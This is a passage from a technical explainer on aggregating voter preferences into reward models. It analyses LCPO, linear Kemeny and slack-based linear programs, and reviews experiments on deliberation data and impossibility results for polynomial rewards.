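2. Take the candidates in order of Copeland score and test each for first place with a linear program. The program looks for a θ that gives this candidate a reward at least 1 higher than every other candidate's, and that also puts the preferred candidate of every unanimous pair at least 1 above the other. The first candidate to pass the test gets first place.
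3. Fill second place in the same way from the remaining candidates, with the first place as an extra constraint. Continue until every place is filled.

"Leximax" means this way of filling places one by one from the top. If candidates have the same Copeland score, a fixed order breaks the tie.

LCPO runs at most m tests for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, and each test is a linear program in d unknowns. Nasipuri and colleagues used 2,000 candidates in their experiment on deliberation data. At that size, LCPO could need up to about two million linear programs. It still runs in polynomial time, but a Bradley–Terry fit solves only one optimisation problem.

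For an example in the plane, return to the triangle with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 2), c at (0, 0) and e in the centre at (1, 1). There are three voters:

| Voter's θ | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Reward of e | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | a, e, b, c |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | b, e, a, c |
| (−1, −2) | −4 | −5 | 0 | −3 | c, e, a, b |

Everyone ranks e second, so e beats each rival by two votes to one. The Copeland scores are 3 for e, 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so the Copeland ranking is e, a, b, c. This ranking isn't feasible because e lies inside the triangle.

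LCPO tests e for first place anyway. The constraints are −θ1 ≥ 1 (e above a), −θ2 ≥ 1 (e above b) and θ1 + θ2 ≥ 1 (e above c). Adding them gives 0 ≥ 3, so e fails. The rule tests a next, and θ = (1, 0) puts a at least 1 above the others, so a takes first place. The rule then tests e for second place, and θ = (2, −1) meets all the constraints, with rewards of 3 for a, 1 for e and 0 for both b and c. Candidate b passes the test for third place with θ = (3, −1), and c comes last. The output is a, e, b, c, which differs from the majority preference only on the order of a and e.

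This profile has no unanimous pairs, so PO placed no constraint on the output. In the plane, with an odd number of voters, the unanimity constraints never change the result even when such pairs exist. If all voters agree on some pair, their parameter vectors lie on one side of a line through the origin, and we can order the voters by angle. For any other pair, a line through the origin separates the voters who prefer one candidate from those who prefer the other, so it splits this ordering at most once. The side that contains the middle voter is always the majority, so the middle voter's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. This ranking is also feasible, so any rule that satisfies PMC returns it, and it respects every unanimous preference because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference.

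The example with nine candidates in four dimensions shows the effect of the unanimity constraints. In the profile where p1 is nobody's favourite, the Copeland scores run from 8 for s and 7 for p1 down to 0 for n1. Candidate s fails the test for first place. Candidate p1 would then come first without the unanimity constraints, but they rule it out because every voter ranks s above it, so p2 takes first place. The final ranking is p2, s, p1, p3, p4, n4, n3, n1, n2, which is the ballot of the voter who favours p2.

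A single dissenter can remove such a constraint. Suppose there are 99 voters, with 33 each favouring p2, p3 and p4, and one more voter joins whose favourite is p1. No majority changes, but the preference for s over p1 is no longer unanimous, so LCPO now puts p1 first and s second, even though 99 of the 100 voters prefer s to p1. This ranking has some justification, because some candidate has to be above s and p1 beats every candidate other than s by at least 67 votes to 33. Still, LCPO treats a vote of 99 to 1 exactly like one of 51 to 49, and only a unanimous vote differently.

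### Four guarantees and the assumption behind them

Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Majority consistency requires that if more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate also comes first in the output. Winner monotonicity requires that the candidate who comes first in the output stays there if a voter moves that candidate up and changes nothing else.

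The proofs rely to different degrees on the assumption that each voter's ranking is feasible.

PO holds by construction, provided that the rule returns an output. The assumption that each voter's ranking comes from some θ matters most here, because any such θ meets all the unanimity constraints together. The candidate at the top of that voter's ranking would pass the test for first place, so the rule can always fill it. The rule can also fill every later place, because the θ used to fill one place also ranks the remaining candidates, and the highest of them can take the next.

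PMC does not need the assumption, because the argument uses only the feasibility of the majority ranking, which is already a condition of the axiom. If a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it is the Copeland ranking, and it respects every unanimous preference because a unanimous vote is also a majority. Each candidate therefore passes its test on the first attempt.

The rule satisfies majority consistency. A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first beats every rival, so the rule tries that candidate in first place before any other. This works because, by assumption, each supporter's ballot is a feasible ranking, and it puts the candidate first and respects unanimity. A candidate can also beat every rival without being most voters' first choice, as e and s do, but then a linear reward may not be able to put it first.

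For winner monotonicity, suppose the output ranks a first and one voter moves a up. Only a's Copeland score can rise, so no candidate overtakes a in the order of testing. The change can create unanimous preferences for a over others. It can't remove any, because it only reverses preferences for another candidate over a, and if one of those had been unanimous, a would not have come first. Every candidate that failed the test for first place before therefore fails again if the rule tests it ahead of a. The old output still passes, because each new constraint puts a above another candidate and a was already first. This step assumes nothing about the altered ballot, only that the rule originally returned an output.

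Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test the assumption without collecting complete rankings. If no parameter vector satisfies all the unanimous preferences, LCPO cannot rank any candidate first, so it returns nothing. Their own method handles this case by adding a correction to each candidate's reward.

LCPO doesn't need complete rankings, only the direction of each majority and the list of unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate by sampling. If the same group of voters answers every question, any one voter's ranking is feasible and respects the group's unanimous preferences. But if a different annotator judges each pair, and each pair is judged only once, every answer counts as unanimous. The linear program then has to satisfy all the answers, and a single contradiction among them leaves the rule without an output.

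It is also unclear whether PMC is desirable. On the six candidates, LCPO returns the ranking of the two majority voters, and it would do the same if they outnumbered the dissenters by only 51 to 49. Hollender and Kraiczy raise this concern about a version of PMC for directions in the embedding. When the votes come from two opposing blocs, the required output jumps from one bloc's direction to the other's as the second bloc's share of the votes passes one half. They suggest that in many applications one may prefer something in between.

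### Kemeny and plurality in the linear model

Other voting rules also need changes before they can output a linear reward. Filling places from the top works with any scores. Ge and colleagues apply it to plurality scores, which count how many voters rank each candidate first, and call the result leximax plurality. The Kemeny rule is easier to adapt because it already searches over rankings. It counts the pairs that each voter orders differently from a ranking and picks the ranking with the lowest total. Linear Kemeny searches only the feasible rankings.

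These rules also differ on separability, the axiom that if a rule outputs the same ranking for two groups of voters, it should output that ranking for the combined group. For example, a developer who collected judgements in two countries and got the same reward ranking from each would be surprised if pooling the data changed it.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
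|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

LCPO inherits its failure of separability from the ordinary Copeland rule. In Ge and colleagues' example, candidate a scores one point more than b in each of two elections, but b beats everyone when the votes are combined. Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority, so they do not add up across groups. Disagreement counts do add up, which is why linear Kemeny is separable. A ranking with the fewest disagreements in both groups also has the fewest in total. (Winner monotonicity holds for a similar reason. Moving the winner up past k candidates on one ballot removes k disagreements from the winning ranking, and at most k from any other.)

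In ordinary voting, the Kemeny rule satisfies PO. Its linear version can violate PO when the candidates' positions make several comparisons depend on one another. Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives a small example with five candidates at A = (20, 0, 0), B = (0, 20, 0), C = (0, 10, 10), D = (0, 0, 1) and E = (1, 0, 0). Ranking A above B requires θ1 > θ2, ranking B above C requires θ2 > θ3, and ranking D above E requires θ3 > θ1. No θ satisfies all three inequalities, so the ranking A, B, C, D, E is not feasible.

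Ge and colleagues build a longer chain of this kind, with seven features and 20 candidates in seven blocks. All voters rank the blocks in the same order. The first block contains candidates 1 and 2, with 1 above 2 when θ1 > θ2. Each of the other six blocks contains three candidates on a line, and their order depends on one more inequality: θ2 > θ3, θ3 > θ4 and so on, up to θ7 > θ1. The seven inequalities cannot all hold, so every linear reward breaks at least one. Each of the six voters breaks just one inequality, a different one of the last six. All six therefore rank candidate 1 above candidate 2, and five of the six agree on the order within each of the other blocks.

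A feasible ranking that breaks θ1 > θ2 has 6 disagreements on the unanimous pair. Each of the other six blocks adds 3 more, from its one dissenting voter and three pairs, for a total of 24. A ranking that keeps candidate 1 above candidate 2 has to reverse another block. That block then has 5 × 3 = 15 disagreements, and the five remaining blocks add another 15, for a total of 30. Linear Kemeny therefore puts candidate 2 above candidate 1 and violates PO. It also violates majority consistency, since all six voters rank candidate 1 first. As in the six-candidate example, a unanimous preference is overridden because it concerns only one pair, while the conflicting preferences concern several. Theorem 3.1 does not apply here because the penalty is not convex, but the outcome is similar.

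Adding the unanimity constraints to linear Kemeny restores PO but violates separability. With candidate 1 kept above candidate 2, the six voters' rankings tie at 30 disagreements. Suppose the tie-break picks the first voter's ranking, which reverses the second block. Now take a second group of three voters, where two submit the first voter's ranking and the third submits the ranking that breaks only θ1 > θ2. The rule again returns the first voter's ranking, with 4 disagreements. When the groups combine, only eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 above candidate 2, so the constraint no longer applies. The first voter's ranking now has 34 disagreements, and the ranking that breaks only θ1 > θ2 has 32. The combined output therefore differs from the ranking returned for each group, and the new winner is candidate 2, whom only one of the nine voters ranks first.

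Linear Kemeny can also require a lot of computation. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, and the method Ge and colleagues mention for the linear version is to score every ranking and check which are feasible. This is more manageable in a few dimensions, where few rankings are feasible, but impractical in an embedding with thousands of features.

Leximax plurality takes much less computation. The candidate with the most first places always comes first, because at least one voter ranks it first and that voter's ranking is feasible. The rule is also separable, because plurality scores add up across groups. But it uses only each voter's first choice. Suppose that on the triangle's corners, four voters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a. The majority ranking is b, c, a, which is feasible, yet leximax plurality puts a first. It can fail PO even when all the voters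 submit the ranking a, b, c, because b and c both have zero first places and the tie-break may put c above b. With 100 voters and thousands of responses, at most 100 responses would have a score above zero, and the tie-break would decide the order in which the rule tests all the rest.

### New candidates

All of these axioms apply only to the candidates on the list. LCPO returns a ranking of that list. To score a new response, a developer has to choose one of the parameter vectors that produce this ranking. The rule doesn't determine which one, because the linear program accepts any θ that meets its constraints.

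The choice of vector can change how new responses are ranked. With the six candidates at the positions used earlier, the vectors (1, 4) and (1, 2.1) both produce LCPO's output, a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. Suppose a new response is added at (−1, 0.3). The two majority voters give it a reward of 0.2 and the third voter gives it a reward of 1, so all three prefer it to c, whose reward is always 0. The vector (1, 4) also ranks it above c, but (1, 2.1) gives it a reward of −0.37 and ranks it below c. A developer who deployed the second vector would satisfy PO on every pair of the original candidates but reverse a unanimous preference when the new response is added.

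A longer list adds comparisons, and each one can shrink the cone of suitable parameter vectors. Developers could also add each new response to the list and rerun the rule, but that would require new votes every time, and the new majorities could change the Copeland scores and reorder the old candidates. Hollender and Kraiczy instead restate PO so that it covers every comparison direction in the embedding, whether or not anyone has voted on it.

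## Adding a correction to each candidate when no linear reward satisfies the axioms

LCPO needs at least one parameter vector that respects every unanimous preference, and it returns nothing when there isn't one. Nasipuri and colleagues wanted a method that works on any set of votes. They let the reward depart from the linear model by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each candidate:

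r(c) = θ · x(c) + ε(c)

The slack ε(c) can be positive or negative. Enough slack can produce any ranking, even when θ is zero. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore minimize the total slack, the sum of |ε(c)| over all candidates, while requiring the reward to satisfy PO and follow the majority. They interpret this minimum as a measure of how far the votes are from what a linear reward can express.

### The smallest correction

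A linear program finds it:

minimise Σ |ε(c)|
subject to r(a) ≥ r(b) + η for every pair (a, b) in P,
and −1 ≤ θj ≤ 1 for every feature j

P is a list of candidate pairs, each with the preferred candidate first. It contains every unanimous preference and as many of the other majority preferences as the method can keep without contradiction. The margin η is a positive number that the developer chooses in advance. Like the 1 in the feasibility test, it rules out ties. The limits on θ stop the program from meeting a large margin just by making the rewards larger.

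If candidates a, b and c lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and one voter ranks them b, c, a, no linear reward produces this ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that θ = 1 does so if b gets a slack of 1.001, which puts b just ahead of c. With a margin of 0.001, however, the program sets θ to 0.0005 and gives b a much smaller slack of 0.0015, so the rewards of b, c and a are 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The program shrinks θ because a larger θ gives c a larger lead over b, which takes more slack to undo.

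Decision analysts have used a similar device since 1982. Their method, UTA, infers one person's values from a few ranked alternatives. It gives each of these alternatives one slack variable for upward corrections and one for downward corrections, and minimises their sum (Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues, 2016, *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*). The fitted function then ranks all the other alternatives. UTA also requires the weights to sum to 1, so the fitted function cannot shrink to zero. Nasipuri and colleagues set an upper limit on θ but no lower one, which matters when interpreting their slack figures.

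### Breaking cycles without dropping a unanimous pair

Adding slack to each candidate's reward cannot satisfy the constraints from a Condorcet cycle. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, summing the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 3η whatever the rewards are, which is impossible because η is positive. When the votes contain a cycle, the simplest response is to drop every majority preference that isn't unanimous.

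Nasipuri and colleagues show what this costs. They put four candidates c1, c2, c3 and c4 on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 1.5. Three voters rank them

- c4, c1, c2, c3
- c4, c2, c3, c1
- c3, c1, c2, c4

Candidate c4 beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the other three form a cycle. The voters don't all agree on any pair, so the program would have no constraints left. It could return θ = 1 with no slack, which puts c3 first even though two of the three voters rank c4 first.

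The paper's better method counts how many rivals beat each candidate by majority vote, orders the candidates from fewest defeats to most, and drops only the majority preferences that contradict this order. Here c4 has no defeats and the others have two each. If the tie-break orders those three c1, c2, c3, the method drops only the preference for c3 over c1. The program then has to put c4 first, which it does with θ = −η and a slack of 2.5η on c4.

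This method never drops a unanimous preference, for the same reason that the ordinary Copeland rule satisfies PO. If every voter prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every candidate that beats a, so a comes earlier in the order and the preference for a over b stays in P. Likewise, a candidate that beats every rival has no defeats, so it comes first in the order and keeps all its victories.

With slack included, the reward therefore satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency on any profile. This program, which Nasipuri and colleagues call LP2, is a single linear program with d + 2m variables, while the number of programs LCPO needs can grow with the square of m.

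LP2 also follows the majority more often than Ge and colleagues require. Their version of PMC exempts a rule when no linear reward can match the majority ranking. Slack makes every ranking possible, so the exemption no longer applies. On the triangle with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 2), c at (0, 0) and e in the centre at (1, 1), the majority ranking was e, a, b, c, but LCPO returned a, e, b, c. LP2 returns the majority ranking, with θ = (η, 0) and a slack of 2η on e.

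### Testing whether any linear reward would do

We can prove that the triangle needs slack by adding up comparisons. Take the preference for e over a three times, the preference for a over b twice, and the preference for b over c once. Together they require

3r(e) − r(a) − r(b) − r(c) > 0

The left-hand side is zero for every linear reward, because e lies at the average of the other three positions. So no θ satisfies all three preferences.

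The multiples behave like a flow through the candidates, with 3 units going from e to a, 2 from a to b and 1 from b to c. Candidate e sends out 3 units more than it receives, and each of the others receives 1 more than it sends out. In general, give each pair (a, b) in P a weight μ(a, b) ≥ 0. The net flow out of a candidate is

ν(a) = Σ μ(a, b) − Σ μ(b, a)

where the first sum runs over the pairs that a wins and the second over the pairs that a loses. The flow is feature-balanced if

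Σ ν(a) · x(a) = 0

that is, if the candidates' feature vectors, weighted by net flow, cancel out. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that some linear reward gets every pair in P right exactly when the only feature-balanced flow is zero everywhere. One direction is the addition above. The other follows from Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about systems of linear inequalities.

A feature-balanced flow is thus a short proof of impossibility that anyone can check by arithmetic. It also gives a lower bound on the slack. With the margin included, the same sum over the triangle gives

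3ε(e) − ε(a) − ε(b) − ε(c) ≥ 6η

The left-hand side is at most three times the total slack, so the total slack must be at least 2η, and LP2 uses exactly 2η.

Unlike a flow, positive slack alone does not prove that no linear reward can rank every pair correctly, because the required margin η may be too large. On the six candidates of the Bradley–Terry counterexample, θ = (1, 4) produces the majority ranking. The limits on θ shrink this vector to (0.25, 1), which puts c′ only 0.025 ahead of c, and no permitted vector achieves a wider margin on every pair. LP2 therefore has zero slack for any η up to 0.025 but positive slack at η = 0.1, even though a linear reward can rank every pair correctly.

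The test also covers everything in P, so a failure may be unrelated to PO. The triangle, for example, has no unanimous pairs but still fails. To find out whether a linear reward can satisfy PO, a developer would run the test on only the unanimous pairs.

### Scoring a new response

In effect, slack adds m new features to the embedding, one per listed candidate, each equal to 1 for that candidate and 0 for all the others. A response not on the list has a 0 for all of these features, so only θ contributes to its score.

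A developer also can't sensibly keep the corrections for old candidates and omit them for new ones. On the triangle with η = 0.1, the corrected rewards are 0.3 for e, 0.2 for a, 0.1 for b and 0 for c. A new response at (1.01, 1) is almost identical to e, but without a correction its reward is 0.101, which puts it below a. Nasipuri and colleagues accept that only θ is practical to deploy when there are many more candidates than features, but the axioms are guaranteed only for the corrected rewards.

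Ranking by θ alone can violate PO even when every voter has linear preferences. P depends only on which candidate the majority prefers in each pair, so if the program breaks ties consistently, ranking by θ is a majority-only rule. Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule fails PO in the linear model. Hollender and Kraiczy want PO to hold for points anywhere in the embedding space, which corrections defined only for the listed candidates cannot guarantee.

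### Least slack can mean more reversals

Since developers would discard the slack, they need a θ that orders as many pairs as possible correctly without it. LP2 does not optimize for this. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the problem with four candidates in one dimension, at −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single voter who ranks them c3, c2, c4, c1. With a margin of 1, LP2 sets θ to −1/62, or about −0.016.

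| Candidate, in the voter's order | Feature | Linear reward | Slack | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| c2 | −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| c4 | 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| c1 | −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

The corrected rewards reproduce the voter's ranking with a total slack of 3.03. Without the slack, the ranking is c1, c2, c3, c4, which reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences. Any positive θ would rank the candidates c4, c3, c2, c1 and reverse only two preferences, c3 over c4 and c2 over c4.

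LP2 gives θ the worse sign because slack measures the size of errors, not their number. Candidate c4 is so far away that even a small positive θ lifts it well above c2 and c3, and the slack has to close that gap. A small negative θ puts c4 a full unit below c2 without any slack, and the three candidates it puts in the wrong order are so close together that correcting them takes little slack.

An obvious remedy is to charge for wrong pairs directly. Nasipuri and colleagues define a second program that minimises

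Σ |ε(c)| + λ · (number of pairs in P that θ alone fails to rank correctly by the margin η)

One such failure counts as much as λ units of slack. Raising λ never increases the number of failures, and once λ is large enough, that number is the smallest any permitted θ can achieve. In the four-point example, the program switches to a positive θ when λ passes about 30.5. Separating neighbours by the full margin then requires θ = 1, and total slack jumps to 64.

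Counting failures requires integer variables, which make a program impractical at scale. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore relax the count into an amount. Their third program, LP3, minimises

Σ |ε(c)| + λ · Σ max(0, η − θ · (x(a) − x(b)))

where the second sum runs over the pairs in P. A pair that θ ranks correctly by at least η adds nothing to that sum, and any other pair adds its shortfall. This is a hinge loss fitted to majority labels, so the second term has the same form as the majority-based loss of Ge and colleagues. With λ = 0, LP3 is the same as LP2. As λ grows, it turns into an ordinary loss-based fit to the majority's choices, with the slack as an afterthought.

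The relaxed penalty also measures the size of the shortfalls, so it can have the same fault as LP2. In the four-point example, the total shortfall over all six pairs is smallest at θ = −1/62, where the slack is also smallest, so LP3 keeps the four reversals at every value of λ. The paper instead reports that λ = 30 gives θ = 0.0158 and two reversals. Those figures are right only if the program penalizes shortfalls on just the three pairs of neighbours in the voter's ranking. Even then, the positive and negative solutions tie exactly at λ = 30. The experiments suggest that LP3 reduces reversals in typical data, but this example does not show it.

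### How much the margin determines

Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the total slack of LP3 is never more than the smaller of these two amounts:

η · ⌊m²/4⌋ + λ · η · |P|

(η + Δ√d) · ⌊m²/4⌋

Here |P| is the number of pairs in P, Δ is the largest distance between the two candidates in any pair in P, and ⌊m²/4⌋ is m²/4 rounded down.

The first bound comes from setting θ to zero. The slacks alone must then space the m candidates η apart, which takes a total slack of η⌊m²/4⌋ if they are centred on zero. The linear reward falls short by exactly η on every pair, so the penalty adds λη|P|. The optimal objective value cannot exceed the value of this solution. The second bound does not involve λ, so raising λ can increase the slack only up to a fixed limit. With every entry of θ between −1 and 1, the linear reward can put a pair in the wrong order by at most Δ√d, so spacing the slacks η + Δ√d apart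 always repairs the ranking.

The first bound is proportional to η, which the developer chooses. Nasipuri and colleagues state as a main result that if η is at most of order 1/m², total slack stays below a constant however many candidates there are. This is true, but it mostly reflects the choice of units. In the four-point example, reducing the margin from 1 to 0.01 divides both θ and the slack by 100. The total slack falls from 3.03 to 0.03, but θ still reverses the same four pairs.

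They also show that the bound cannot be much lower by constructing profiles that need slack of at least half of η⌊m²/4⌋. In these profiles, all the candidates are so close together that no permitted θ separates any two by more than η/2. A linear reward can still rank some of these profiles perfectly. If the candidates lie along a short arc in the order of the ranking, a suitable θ orders every pair correctly, but by less than η. Slack is then needed because of the margin, even though the votes fit the features well.

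A slack figure is informative when compared with the slack needed when θ = 0, because both change in proportion to η when the margin is small. For the four points, the slack is 3.03 compared with 4, so the single feature reduces the correction by only about a quarter.

### Simulated voters

Nasipuri and colleagues compared LP2 and LP3 with a linear Bradley–Terry fit, scoring all three by θ alone. In their main simulation, 11 voters ranked 50 candidates with 25 random features. A random parameter vector produced a reference ranking, and each voter's ranking was drawn from a Mallows model centered on it, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the reference. The dispersion parameter φ varied from 0, where every voter's ranking matches the reference, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely.

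Over twenty random repetitions at each value of φ, LP3 reversed the fewest pairs in P, both unanimous and non-unanimous. Bradley–Terry reversed substantially more, and its disadvantage grew as the voters became more scattered. LP2 necessarily used the least slack. In a smaller run with six candidates and five features, LP2 and LP3 reversed no pairs, because every ranking is feasible when there are at most d + 1 candidates in general position.

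Another simulation varied λ from 0 to 200. The total shortfall fell steadily as λ rose. The number of reversed pairs also tended to fall, but not at every step, because LP3 penalizes shortfalls rather than the number of reversals.

### Five hundred deliberations

For real votes, Nasipuri and colleagues used the Habermas Machine data, in which five people ranked four statements on each question. According to PrefLib, a public library of election data, the data set has 2,710 such elections, and a language model wrote the statements from the participants' own opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the machine also uses its own reward model to predict how each person would rank many candidate statements and to simulate an election among them. Nasipuri and colleagues used people's actual rankings instead of these predictions.

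Each trial drew 500 elections at random, which gave 2,000 statements. An open text-embedding model turned every question and statement into 768 features. Participants compared only statements about their own group's question, so P consisted of 500 separate pieces, but a single θ had to apply to all of them. The margin was 0.00001.

| Method | All pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Total slack |
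|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.00207 |
| LP3 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.00249 |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | none |

Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction in total violations, but that figure is the drop in percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. LP3 removed about 92% of the reversals. Its lead over LP2 is much less certain, because each program's total varied by about one percentage point from trial to trial.

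The slack figures are small partly because the margin is tiny. With θ = 0, four statements need a slack of at most 4η, so 500 questions need at most 0.02. LP2 used about a tenth of that and LP3 about an eighth, so the linear part removed most of the need for slack on these data.

Part of the gap between the methods comes from the way the experiment scores them. LP2 and LP3 fit the majority's choice in each pair, and the score is the share of those same choices that θ reverses. Bradley–Terry fits the vote counts instead. Even if it could give each candidate any score, it would follow the Borda ranking and contradict some majorities. The paper does not include a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels, which many developers use and which would have been a closer comparison. It also limited its Bradley–Terry fit to 100 iterations and kept every entry of θ between −1 and 1. The limit on θ can hurt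 Bradley–Terry, which benefits from wide reward gaps, far more than it hurts a program that requires gaps of only 0.00001.

The differences among four statements span at most three dimensions, so 500 questions give at most 1,500 independent comparisons. A vector of 768 weights, one per feature, can satisfy any 768 independent comparisons exactly, whichever statements the voters prefer. A low rate of reversals on the fitted pairs is therefore partly due to the number of features.

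In their appendix, Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The last column of the table gives LP3's slack as a share of the maximum slack that θ = 0 could need.

| Questions | Features | All pairs reversed: LP3 | All pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous reversed: LP3 | Unanimous reversed: Bradley–Terry | LP3's slack as a share |
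|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27.95% | 31.30% | 13.69% | 14.93% | 72% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | 5.70% | 47% |
| 500 | 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% | 66% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% | 44% |
| 500 | 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% | 12% |

With 150 features, LP3's lead over Bradley–Terry shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 2. On unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry did better than LP3 in five of the eight settings with reduced features, including all four with 500 questions. This is probably because a 5–0 vote affects a Bradley–Terry fit more than a 3–2 vote does, while LP3 penalizes errors on both equally. It is a drawback of LP3 for developers who care most about PO.

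It also looks avoidable at full size. Roughly 760 of the 3,000 pairs in a trial were unanimous, slightly fewer than the number of weights, so a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference probably exists. LCPO would require such a reward. LP3 could too, if θ alone had to rank the unanimous pairs correctly and slack were used only for the rest. But it would then have no solution on data where the unanimous pairs conflict.

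Every percentage in both tables comes from pairs that the methods had already used to fit θ. Nasipuri and colleagues ran no test on held-out statements or questions in the main experiments or the appendix. Researchers who work with UTA know that a value function can fit the listed alternatives closely and still generalise poorly to others. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* and add a complexity penalty to prevent it. The deliberation data would allow a direct check, because each trial leaves 2,210 elections unused. The experiment shows that LP3 finds a θ that agrees with most of the majorities used to fit it, but not whether that θ ranks new statements any better than Bradley–Terry does.

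## Polynomials and small neural networks in place of a linear reward

Slack lets each listed candidate's reward depart from the linear model, but it can't score a new response. Polynomials and neural networks are also more flexible than a linear reward, and they can score any response that has features. Bradley–Terry satisfies PO when every candidate can have any score, so one might suspect that a reward somewhat richer than a linear one would be enough to satisfy PO too.

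At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Hollender and Kraiczy presented a negative answer for polynomials. In a later revision of the paper, they added one for small neural networks. In both cases, they keep the voters linear and the embedding fixed, and enlarge only the set of rewards from which the rule can choose. (Enriching the embedding is a different remedy, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) bears on it.)

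### Polynomials of any fixed degree

Theorem 1 of Hollender and Kraiczy covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Any rule that minimises such a loss over polynomials up to a fixed degree fails both PO and PMC, even with two features and three voters. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, but the hinge loss is not strictly convex because it consists of two straight pieces.

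The two features are x and y, and k is the highest degree allowed. With k = 2, the reward is a weighted sum of x, y, x², xy and y², with no constant term because adding a constant changes no ranking. This reward is still linear, but in five features instead of two. The theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't settle this case, because their proof relies on being able to place candidates anywhere in the feature space. Here x and y determine the other three features, and the voters care only about x and y.

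The proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 candidates for a polynomial reward of degree k, or 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic, 14 for a cubic and 112 for degree 10. The quadratic case is small enough to work through with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Two of the three voters prefer the candidate with the larger x, and the third prefers the one with the larger y. Candidate c1 is at (0, 0) and c0 is at (δ, δ), where δ is a small positive number, so all three voters prefer c0 to c1. From c1 to c7, x rises and y falls at every step, so the voters split two to one on every pair except c0 and c1.

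Suppose first that δ is zero, so that c0 and c1 coincide and must share a reward, which we can fix at 0. The other six candidates can have any rewards. Voters disagree on every comparison between candidates at different positions, so very large reward gaps produce a large loss, as in the budget explanation of the six-candidate example. The loss is also strictly convex, so exactly one set of rewards minimizes it. These rewards rise from c2 to c7, in line with the majority.

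Hollender and Kraiczy compute these scores before choosing the positions. They place each candidate at a point where −x − y equals its best score. Many points meet this condition, so they can also put c2, c3 and c4 on the line 2x + y = 1, and c5, c6 and c7 on the line 2x + y = 2.

| Candidate | Position | Best free score, equal to −x − y |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c2 | (1.27, −1.54) | 0.27 |
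| c3 | (1.44, −1.89) | 0.44 |
| c4 | (1.62, −2.24) | 0.62 |
| c5 | (2.79, −3.58) | 0.79 |
| c6 | (2.97, −3.94) | 0.97 |
| c7 | (3.16, −4.31) | 1.16 |

The reward −x − y thus reaches the lowest possible loss on these candidates. But it falls when either x or y rises while the other stays fixed, which is the opposite of what the voters want. It fits because y falls faster than x rises along the list, so −x − y rises with x and ranks the seven candidates in the same order as the majority voters, who prefer a larger x.

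### Why no other quadratic does as well

Because of the two lines, a quadratic reward that matches the same scores cannot behave differently near c1. Suppose another quadratic gives all seven candidates in the table their best scores. Subtracting −x − y from it leaves a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at all seven points.

Along a straight line, such a polynomial is an ordinary quadratic in one variable, which has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The difference has three zeros on each line, so it is zero along both lines in full. It must therefore be a multiple of

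(2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2)

This product equals 2 at the origin, but the difference is zero there because c1 is one of the seven points. The multiple is therefore zero, so −x − y is the only optimal quadratic. For degree k, the same argument needs k + 1 candidates on each of k lines, plus c0 and c1, for a total of k(k + 1) + 2.

The last step moves c0 slightly away from c1, to (δ, δ). Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best polynomial does not change abruptly as δ moves away from zero, so for small δ it stays close to −x − y. That reward gives c0 a score of −2δ and c1 a score of 0, so the fit ranks c1 above c0, reversing the only preference all the voters share. It also fails PMC, because the two majority voters share a ranking that the reward x reproduces exactly, and the fitted reward swaps the last two candidates in that ranking.

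The reversal occurs only when the two candidates are close together, with δ below roughly 0.006 in the quadratic example and about 0.014 in the four-candidate version for linear rewards. At δ = 0.001, the best quadratic gives c0 a reward of about −0.0017, a gap so small that even heavy optimisation (β = 100 in the idealised training described earlier) would shift the odds between the two responses by less than 20%. The reversal therefore does little harm for nearby responses. But as δ shrinks, the fitted reward approaches −x − y everywhere, including at points far from the list. A new response at (1, 1) would get a reward of nearly −2, although every voter would clearly prefer it to c1.

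### Networks with one hidden layer

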